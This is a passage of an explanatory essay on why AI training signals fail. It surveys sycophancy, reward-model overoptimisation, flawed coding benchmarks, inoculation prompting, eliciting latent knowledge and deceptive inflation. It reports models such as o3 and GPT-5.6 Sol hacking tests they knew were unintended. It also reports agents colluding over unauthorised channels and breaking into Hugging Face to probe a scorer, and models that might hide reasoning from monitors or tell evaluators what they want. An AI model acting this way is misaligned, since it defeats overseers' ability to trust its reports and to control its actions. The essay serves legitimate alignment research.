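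The speed of the correction also depended on people recognising the problem once they looked for it. The offline evaluations and the user trial had both favoured the update, but a few testers were uneasy about it, and later many more users could see that the praise was excessive. Similarly, every experiment in which a better signal helped had a source of correct answers. Sharma and colleagues chose statements they knew to be misconceptions. Several people working without a time limit had agreed on the answers to the reading questions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled each claim's validity before testing any model.

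Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few answers by hand are also human judges, so the same convincing errors can fool them. OpenAI can test for excessive praise because its staff can recognize it. They could not write a similar test for a mistaken belief they shared with the raters and users, and a model that agreed with that belief would appear accurate.

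## What does reward hacking show about the limits of training?

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Sycophancy is an example when the evaluator is a person who likes agreement. Reward models and automatic tests also have weaknesses, which researchers can measure more exactly.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes every evaluator as a compressed version of what people want. People may care about truth, tone and safety, but the training algorithm receives a single number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may both receive the highest score. A flaw in an evaluator does no harm until the policy finds an answer that exploits it, so the survey goes too far in calling hacking the inevitable result of optimising a compressed score. How much optimisation it takes to find such an answer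 is a question for experiment.

### When does more optimisation make a model worse?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much a policy can gain from a reward model before the gains reverse. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

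The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell. One formula fitted the gold score under best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and another fitted it under reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly it hurts later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

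The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the policy does best when it picks from about 150 answers. If it picked from 24 million, the chosen answer would be no better on average than a random one, although the proxy would score it far higher. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

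Random noise in the proxy cannot explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus noise with the same variance. An answer that the proxy scores 4 points above average will then be only 2 points above average, on average, by the gold score. The gain is halved, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation pushes the policy toward answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in every comparison in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Systematic error of this kind, like systematic error in labels, can cause further training to make the policy worse.

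Some of these results favour the white-box argument. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, and a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. But Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes and warn that neither policy could deliberately manipulate its evaluator. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

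Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment also leaves out labelling errors. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the curves measure only how far a proxy departs from its labeller. Human raters make mistakes, so a policy trained on their choices could start getting worse by the intended standard while their approval was still rising.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

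Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, so they have no separate reward model to over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for a known bias toward long answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

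Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can optimise with a given number of comparisons. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they reveal nothing about the rest, so a policy can do no better than to pick the best answer among those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, where σ is the spread in quality. Aouad and colleagues use this to limit the average improvement over the starting model:

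improvement ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and p is the proportion of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula uses the smaller of K and the logarithm. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, and with a real proxy it risks making the policy worse. More data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37 per cent.

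Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The peak gold score did grow very slowly with the amount of data, M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and ln M explained 99.0 per cent. That difference was too small to establish the exact formula, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57 per cent. The pattern was similar when random noise changed a third of the labels.

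The theory unrealistically assumes that reward models don't learn about new answers from the ones they have seen. But the slow growth also appeared when the researchers tested their proxies on new prompts, where the proxies had to generalise. The limit applies only to improvement over the starting model, so a model with a good prior may still perform very well. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so the results don't account for systematic mistakes by the labeller.

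OpenAI encountered a harmless version of this problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from an institute that campaigns against building more powerful AI, retells the company's account. One of OpenAI's reward models scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than otherwise similar answers. Models trained with it began to mention creatures, and the pattern spread when OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs. By the test applied earlier to sycophancy, the evaluator was at fault, because it scored the odd answers above the ordinary ones.

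### How often are automatic tests wrong?

Automatic tests aren't biased toward goblins or flattery, but they can still be hacked, because a test checks only what its author thought to check, and sometimes it checks the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues note that people often assume these tests are robust to hacking because they are objective.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable, human-validated subset of an older benchmark. The company later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4 per cent of these had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5 per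 cent, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so flaws were probably more common among them than in the benchmark as a whole. But even if every other problem is sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16 per cent, are faulty. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, another widely used benchmark, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

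These benchmarks are for measuring models and are not the graders that laboratories use in training. Companies rarely publish their training graders, which could be better or worse. But experts had checked the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with particular care, and reinforcement learning needs far more problems than that, so training graders are unlikely to be free of such mistakes.

Suppose a training test makes the same mistake and rejects working solutions that don't match some unstated detail. A model makes four working attempts, but only one happens to match. If each attempt's reward is compared with the average of the other three, the matching attempt gets a push of +1 and the others get −1/3 each. The model learns to guess what the test's author had in mind, which may be fairly harmless and occasionally even useful.

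A test that no honest solution can pass is more dangerous. If all four attempts are honest, they all fail and the model learns nothing. But if one attempt passes by cheating, it gets +1 and the three honest failures get −1/3 each, so training reinforces the cheating and discourages the honest attempts.

A model may learn to cheat even if very few of its training examples do. *Countdown-Code* lets models either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with its test, so researchers can compare passing scores with correct answers. Models learned to tamper from supervised fine-tuning when as little as 1 per cent of the sample answers did so. In the digit experiment, by contrast, a network learned the right answer from labels that were mostly wrong. The results differ because a classifier can output its most probable answer and ignore the rest, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a policy's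 cheating even when it is occasional.

### Do models know when they are cheating?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that misunderstanding the task often does not explain why recent models hack tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got high scores by interfering with the scoring or finding the answers instead of doing the work. The post focuses on o3. After o3 produced a plan to cheat in this way, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

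On some tasks, o3 reliably claimed that its hacks were what the user wanted. Hacking was rare on METR's broadest set of tasks, at 0.7 per cent of runs, though METR thinks it may have missed some cases. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and in one of them o3 eventually hacked every run. METR suggests this was because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, but the tasks may also have been harder. People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated similarly.

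Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. With the original instructions for one task, it planned a hack in 16 of 20 runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it did so in 19 of 20. The difference is only three runs, so the request may not have increased hacking, but it didn't prevent it. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs, although it may have detected that the story was invented.

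Knowing what the user wants doesn't stop a model from hacking, because that knowledge affects an update only if it changes the answer or the score. Training therefore reinforces a hack that the model recognises as cheating as strongly as one that it mistakes for an ingenious solution. Belrose and Pope may well be right that human values are easy for a model to learn, but o3 could often say what users wanted and still did what would score well.

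OpenAI did not train o3 on METR's scores, so METR's tests are not evidence about any particular reward in the model's training. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat on similar tasks in training and carried the habit over. It also considers whether o3 treated the tests as games in which unconventional solutions were fair. METR thinks more training in following users' instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to remove the habit. But hacking annoys customers, so developers already had good reason to fix it, and several had not managed to.

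The problem persisted a year later. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts.

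| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement, but the most generous estimate is at least 24 times the strictest, which shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. If these had been training scores, gradient descent would have strengthened cheating under one rule and weakened it under another, even with the same access to the network.

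METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught several incidents inside the company, and METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### What were the Hugging Face agents trying to do?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known flaws in software. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written.

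METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the findings under the same title, says the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computing resources.

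Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the benchmark's creators had mistakenly included flaws that nobody could exploit. The agents soon worked out which answers the scorer would accept. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they put much of their effort into fooling a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

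The agents pursued the score, but this does not necessarily contradict Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing its task when it could instead complete the task without reward. Agents given impossible tasks never had that choice. They may have valued a pass for its own sake or learned to persist at any task until something passed. Training that rewards passes could produce either result, and the investigation does not establish which occurred.

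The incident took place during an evaluation, so it does not show which rewards produced the behaviour. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the investigators did not examine that period. They also delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

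### Can developers limit the damage without fixing the reward?

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, avoided some of the harm from a flawed training signal without changing the signal. This seems to conflict with the claim that a model is only as good as its training signal. They changed the prompts in supervised fine-tuning to ask openly for the unwanted behaviour. For example, where the sample answers contained code that worked only on the tests provided, the new prompts requested such code. After training, the model was less likely to write code like this when nobody asked for it.

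The update formula for labels suggests why this works. Suppose a model has a 0.05 probability of giving a hacked answer to an ordinary request. If we treat the whole answer as a single token, training on it pushes its raw score up by 0.95. If the prompt asks for a hack and the probability rises to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, and the model can learn to hack on request without becoming more inclined to hack in general. This is a simplification, but it fits another finding, that the prompts that worked best were those that most strongly elicited the bad behaviour before training.

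This is an exception to the simplest form of the thesis, because the trained model was better even though the sample answers were as bad as before. But the improvement still depended on information about the intended standard, which reached the model through the prompt instead of the label. Developers had to know what kind of misbehaviour the answers contained before they could write a prompt that asked for it.

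Later work found limits to the method. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that adds a training stage before fine-tuning to prepare the model. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the prepared model still misbehaved on 21 per cent of similar questions and 17 per cent of other kinds, compared with 49 and 41 per cent without the preparation. The original method did better than the variant on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

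Misbehaviour can also return. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that putting the inoculation phrase, or something close to it, back into the prompt can reactivate the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it. This is a problem for Belrose and Pope's claim that gradient descent will dismantle the circuitry behind a secret plan. If a model misbehaves only after certain phrases, and training never scores its behaviour after those phrases, gradient descent gets no direct signal to remove the misbehaviour.

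### Can correct labels produce a reward hacker?

Inoculation prompting improved a model that trained on bad answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Alex Turner) showed that training on good answers can also make a model worse. They instructed GPT-4o mini to hack coding tests, collected its answers and discarded every answer that contained a hack. They then trained models on the remaining answers, with the instruction removed.

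GPT-4o hacked more often after this training than before it. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had hacked frequently to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after ordinary training, which left the instruction in place. In inoculation, training on bad answers did less harm when the prompt asked for them. The prompt had a similar effect here, where training on good answers helped less when the researchers removed a request for bad ones.

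Hacks that slipped through the filter probably don't explain the effect. The final dataset contained only 146 answers, and one of the researchers read many of them by hand, removing two or three hacks that an AI judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in an earlier version of the experiment, where the model chose between two given programs and no judge was needed to identify the hack.

The reasoning that came before the final answers is a more likely cause. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and pointed out that one of the tests was wrong in 20 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a sample answer, including the reasoning. The labels were perfect for the final answers, but training on the examples also taught the models to think about the tests.

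A commenter on the post predicted that the effect would mostly vanish if the models trained only on the final answers. One of the researchers agreed that the experiment would be valuable but had not yet run it. Models can also pass on habits through text with no visible connection to those habits. This could explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it, since the effect appeared in models other than the one that wrote the answers.

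Turner sees the result as confirming his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so the reasons behind an answer matter as well as the answer. Another reader replied that gradient descent makes whatever internal change most easily reproduces the text, which might not strengthen the computation that originally produced it. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that training can strengthen a habit of written reasoning even when every final answer is right.

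Something similar could happen in ordinary reinforcement learning, where many methods give every token in a response equal credit. If a model considers cheating and then solves the problem honestly, training rewards the passage about cheating too, even when the test is perfectly accurate. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in practice. One reader expected that much longer training on honest answers would eventually reduce hacking, but no test of this appears in the discussion. Still, judging every final answer correctly evidently does not guarantee an honest model.

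METR warns against trying to prevent reward hacking by scoring a model's written reasoning as well. It says that penalising the hacks a monitor detects also rewards those it misses, and could teach the model to leave its real reasoning out of what it writes. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol on its written reasoning, and would prefer that developers fix flaws in the scorer when a monitor finds them.

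## What does training select on tasks that people cannot judge?

Suppose a company trains a model to review long research projects. One project is a five-year trial of a blood-pressure drug, with 40,000 lines of analysis code and a 200-page report. The model writes several reviews of it, and a doctor has one day to score them.

She can check some of the model's remarks. If the model writes in a review that a total in the report doesn't match the data file, she can add up the column herself. Correct remarks of this kind score higher, so the updates make them more common.

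The doctor will also be confidently wrong about something. The trial report treats 600 readings from 60 patients as 600 independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If she learned this shortcut as a student and still thinks it is sound, she will mark down a review that objects to it. The updates then push the model away from the right answer as efficiently as they pushed it toward the right totals.

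On some questions she can't give a usable score. For example, one review recommends five more years of work on this drug, and another recommends switching to a different one. If she leaves those paragraphs unmarked, they produce no update. If she gives them all the same mark, their effects cancel. If she guesses, her marks carry no information about which recommendation is better. The network's own biases can then determine the result, much as reward models still gave longer answers higher scores after training on comparisons with half the labels swapped.

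*Supervising strong learners* (2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal comes from. In Go, a program can tell who won. For many other tasks, people supply demonstrations or judgments, and a third group of tasks is harder than these. The scheme has no separate category for the doctor's mistake about the 600 readings, because her wrong marks are also a human signal. She can decline to score questions she feels unsure about, but that doesn't prevent this mistake, because she feels quite sure about the question.

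What the model writes about the unscored questions depends on how it generalises from the scored ones.

### Predicting the rater or reasoning like one

In *Two kinds of generalization* (2015), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, described two things a system might learn from videos that people have labeled by what they show. It might learn to predict which label a person would choose. Or it might learn to connect videos with descriptions in roughly the way a human brain does, without reference to the person.

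A system that predicts how people will label a video and a system that reasons as people do give the same labels for ordinary videos of apples. But suppose a video shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". The first system will answer "apple" if it expects people to take the money, while the second will answer "not an apple" because the video shows only text.

Christiano thought the result would depend on the kind of solution training favours. A search for the shortest program would tend to find one that predicts the person, since a short program can run long enough to work out what somebody would do. A small circuit can do little computation, so a search for one would tend to find a circuit that looks for apples. A trained neural network is neither the shortest program nor the smallest circuit that fits its data, so this doesn't settle which solution developers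 will get.

Reasoning like the rater also has limits. A model that judged the drug trial exactly as the doctor does would not fall for a bribe, but it would repeat her mistake about the 600 readings. To do better than her, it has to use knowledge she lacks and report its conclusions.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report its latent knowledge. Their example is a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates many sensors and machines to protect a diamond from thieves.

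A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted videos should get high ratings.

Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera may look as good as one that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. They call this latent knowledge, and the problem is to get the predictor to report it.

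They thought more cameras and more attentive raters were worthwhile, but a clever enough plan might still get past both. They also disliked the idea of installing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that was supposed to guard it.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on situations they understand, for instance by putting a weak AI in charge of the machinery so that any tampering with the camera is clumsy and easy to spot. They would then hope that the reporter stays honest in situations they don't understand.

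Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and the reporter only needs to put it into words. But they describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The predictor may keep track of what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of those descriptions fits.
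- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from watching it.

When people understand the situation, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss, so the labels don't favor either. When the camera shows a fake diamond that would fool anybody, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. A search for plans that satisfy both the raters and the human simulator would again reward tampering.

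Christiano and colleagues add that if people ever label an example wrongly, training will favor the human simulator, because it copies the mistake. This is right for mistakes that people make regularly but too strong for random slips, which the simulator couldn't predict either.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for any case, however unlikely, in which a training strategy would fail, because the goal is a strategy that works even in the worst case. The vault example therefore shows that training on easy questions might produce a human simulator, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

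In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano's impression was that a large fraction of optimists expected to find a way to get capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss function. Many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. He disagreed with the sceptics mostly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

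One proposal from a public contest was to reward the reporter for giving answers that depend on hidden facts. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains it with two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, while a direct translator can give different ones, so the reward can distinguish them. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the voltage on a wire, and people who see only the video could not tell which detail it was tracking.

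### What does the impossibility theorem prove?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem mathematically. Its main example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The system reads a report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), receives a question, gives an answer and gets a reward. The paper represents this as a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows showing which things affect which others and what information each decision can use. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system can often make a good guess about it. But the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

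By their definition, an answer is honest if the system considers it the most probable one given what it has observed. If the system puts the chance of sun at 60 per cent, rain at 20 and fog at 20, "The sun is shining" is honest even if the day is foggy. Likewise, an honest football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will make some wrong calls.

A system is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it gets the highest possible expected reward under each one. For example, suppose the wind instrument jams at zero and the evaluator checks answers against another weather station. Once a robustly capable system learns about the fault, it stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements or from typical wind conditions.

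The first results show that if a system is capable enough and has enough information to identify the truth, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. An evaluator who marks answers correctly therefore rewards honesty, even though nobody can see the system's beliefs.

Friedl and colleagues define a learnable mistake as a case in training where the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. Suppose the system assigns a 70 per cent probability to a cold day having been sunny, but the evaluator believes that cold days are cloudy and will mark "cloudy" as correct 80 per cent of the time. The honest answer, "sunny", earns an average reward of 0.2, and "cloudy" earns 0.8. A robustly capable system must take the higher reward, so it answers "cloudy" even though, by its own estimate, that is probably false. Friedl and colleagues prove that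 when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct.

This formalises the copying claim, with the same threshold as in the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions. The system can learn the evaluator's mistakes once the evaluator is wrong more than half the time within a group of cases that the system can recognise.

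The conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Friedl and colleagues call a system honest only if all its answers are honest, so one learnable mistake is enough to make it dishonest. A system could give false answers about cold days and honest answers about everything else, and still get the highest reward in training.

Their other theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all during training but would make some under other conditions. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. The engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss the subtle faults in some harder programs. The proof has four steps:

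1. Take one reward for giving the answer most likely to be true, and another for matching the evaluator.
2. In training, the evaluator is always right, so exactly the same behaviour earns the most under both rewards.
3. A system that always matches the evaluator therefore has a perfect record in training.
4. Outside training, the evaluator is sometimes wrong, and there this system gives the evaluator's answer instead of the honest one.

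If training might produce any system with a perfect record, it might produce this one. The theorem is a version of the indistinguishability claim for questions outside the training data. The drug trial shows how it fits with the theorem on learnable mistakes:

| Question about the trial | Honest model | Evaluation simulator | What the scores favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the total match the data file? (The doctor can check.) | No | No | Neither |
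| Are the 600 readings independent? (The doctor is wrong.) | No | Yes | The evaluation simulator |
| Which drug deserves five more years? (The doctor gives no score.) | The model's best guess | The doctor's likely opinion | Neither |

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Friedl and colleagues state their result as a limit on training that depends only on a system's behaviour and must be certain to produce an honest system. They also assume that, for all the developers know, the training could produce any robustly capable system.

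The argument relies heavily on the indifference assumption, which is that training could produce any system with a perfect record. Under that assumption, we only need to find one dishonest system with a perfect record, and the evaluation simulator is one. Real training starts from a pretrained model and changes it in small steps, so some of these systems are far more likely than others. Belrose and Pope would say that the likely ones are good. But the assumption concerns what developers know, so they can't reject it without evidence that their training favours honest models, even if it does.

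The demand for certainty is also much stricter than the standard engineers usually accept. A method that produced an honest model 999 times out of 1,000 would not meet it. The theorem is compatible with that success rate and also with a rate of one in 1,000.

Even a strong prior gives limited protection once learnable mistakes enter the data. Suppose training worked like Bayes' rule and weighed only two possibilities, an honest model and an evaluation simulator, with starting odds of 99 to 1 in favour of honesty. If the evaluator is always right, both fit the data equally well and the odds don't change. If each mistaken label is four times as likely under the simulator, four of them change the odds to 99 to 256, and the probability of honesty falls to 28 per cent. But training a real network has many other possible outcomes. The network might learn that this doctor likes one statistical shortcut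 and stay honest about everything else, which would be a much smaller failure.

The restriction to behaviour is the most promising one to drop. Ordinary gradient descent, which the white-box argument relies on, adjusts a network's internal parameters but computes those adjustments from a score. If the score depends only on the model's answers, two models that always give the same answers will get the same scores however different they are inside, so the restriction still applies. To escape the theorem this way, developers have to use the model's internal activity as evidence about whether it is honest. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability research for this purpose. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* pursues the related idea of detecting when a model's prediction that the diamond will appear safe has a different internal cause than usual.

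Some assumptions make the problem easier than it is. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. Christiano and colleagues regarded the lack of such a match as a central difficulty. The theorem on learnable mistakes also covers only systems whose answers don't change the world they describe, such as a weather reporter, which excludes a system that can move the cameras.

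### What if evaluators see only part of what happened?

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies systems that can affect what their evaluators see. It models evaluators who observe part of a system's work, form a belief about the rest and give feedback based on that belief. It proves conditions under which RLHF leads to at least one of two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification.

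Deceptive inflation means making the evaluator think the work is better than it is. Suppose the reviewer in the drug trial also has to rerun the analysis, and the doctor sees only a summary. A successful rerun is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. The doctor gives 0 if the summary contains an error message and 0.8 if it doesn't, because she knows that most reruns without a message in the summary succeeded. A model whose rerun failed can therefore raise its score from 0 to 0.8 by leaving the message out, without improving the work.

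Overjustification means sacrificing too much useful work to impress the evaluator. A model whose rerun succeeded could add a long log that proves it, but this takes time away from the review. The model's score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, while the value of its work falls from 1 to 0.9.

The doctor in this example reasons sensibly from what she can see. Being more careful would not help her much, because a run with a missing error message looks the same as a successful one. Lang and colleagues also considered developers who know exactly what their evaluators can see and correct for it. Sometimes the feedback then contains enough information to recover what people want, but in other realistic cases several answers fit the feedback equally well.

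A simple version of this happened in 2017, when people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by comparing videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Researchers discovered the trick, which would have been obvious from another angle. The vault problem is harder because the system might have found a trick that works from every available angle.

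### Does honesty carry over from easy questions to hard ones?

The theorem doesn't answer this question, but some experimental results are encouraging. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) trained language models with up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to university-level science and mathematics. These models often did about as well as models trained on hard questions. Hard questions are also more expensive to label, and their labels contain more mistakes, so developers can sometimes do better by collecting easy ones.

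This is good evidence that a few easy labels can draw out abilities that a model already has, as in the experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation. But it doesn't show whether the models were honest or were simulating an evaluator. A model that predicted the researchers' answer key for the hard questions would have scored as well as one that reported its own beliefs. To tell them apart, researchers need questions on which the evaluator would be wrong and the model's own belief is correct.

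Another experiment shows why high scores on new questions can mislead. Researchers trained the language model LLaMA-30B to evaluate answers to requests about Python programming, and it then evaluated answers to questions about US history with 84 per cent accuracy. But when the researchers wrote examples designed to reveal what the models had learned, many were not judging whether an answer followed the instructions. They favoured answers that resembled ordinary internet text and to which the network itself assigned high probability. The models also often failed on examples that mentioned an offer of $100, much like the bribe Christiano imagined.

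These models had learned a rough preference that usually gave the right result. This doesn't quite fit either of Christiano's descriptions, because the models hadn't learned to judge answers by the intended standard and weren't carefully predicting a particular rater. Real networks may often fail in this way, so an experiment that rules out an evaluation simulator does not show that the model is honest.

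The most direct test of latent knowledge is *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* (2024). Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes, which are simple formulas that read an answer from a network's internal activity. When "Bob" was in the prompt, the best probe could still recover much of the model's latent knowledge. On questions harder than those used to train it, the probe closed 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

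This supports the white-box argument where the theorem is weakest, because the probe used information that the model's answers did not contain. It also suggests that honesty can carry over from easy questions to hard ones, at least when researchers read it from the right place in the model. But Mallen and colleagues could tell which probe worked because they had created the errors themselves and knew the correct answers. If a model represents both the truth and the doctor's opinion, a probe trained on her labels could learn to report either one, so the same ambiguity arises inside the network.

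Researchers have proposed a more natural test using translation, in which the model knows more than its evaluators without first being taught a strange habit. Evaluators who know only English would train a model that also knows French to answer questions about French texts, using only questions whose answers they can be confident of. French speakers would then check whether the model answers the remaining questions honestly.

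In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still listed studies of whether honesty generalises from easy to hard tasks among the work they would like to see. The evidence so far is too limited to estimate the probability that a leading model will be honest about questions nobody can check. In METR's conversations with o3, the model admitted that some of its hacks went against the user's wishes but defended others, which is a reason for some caution about assuming either honesty or dishonesty.

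### Can testing take the place of a judge?

Pope responds to doubts about training by arguing that developers can test a finished model in millions of situations. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose adds that people can run many controlled experiments on an AI system, cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language and return it to an earlier state. She thinks these abilities would put developers in a better position than parents or teachers, even without access to the model's parameters.

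These are real advantages, but someone still has to judge the results. Suppose the doctor writes a million test questions and gives the wrong answer to the 2 per cent that are about repeated readings from the same patients. A model that is always right will pass 98 per cent of her tests, while an evaluation simulator will pass all of them. With a million questions, she can measure both rates to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so she will be extremely confident that the simulator is better, and even more confident with ten million.

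An explanation has the same weakness. If the model argues that 600 readings from 60 patients are independent, the doctor will probably find the argument convincing. She can easily restore an earlier version, but she has no reason to until she notices that something is wrong.

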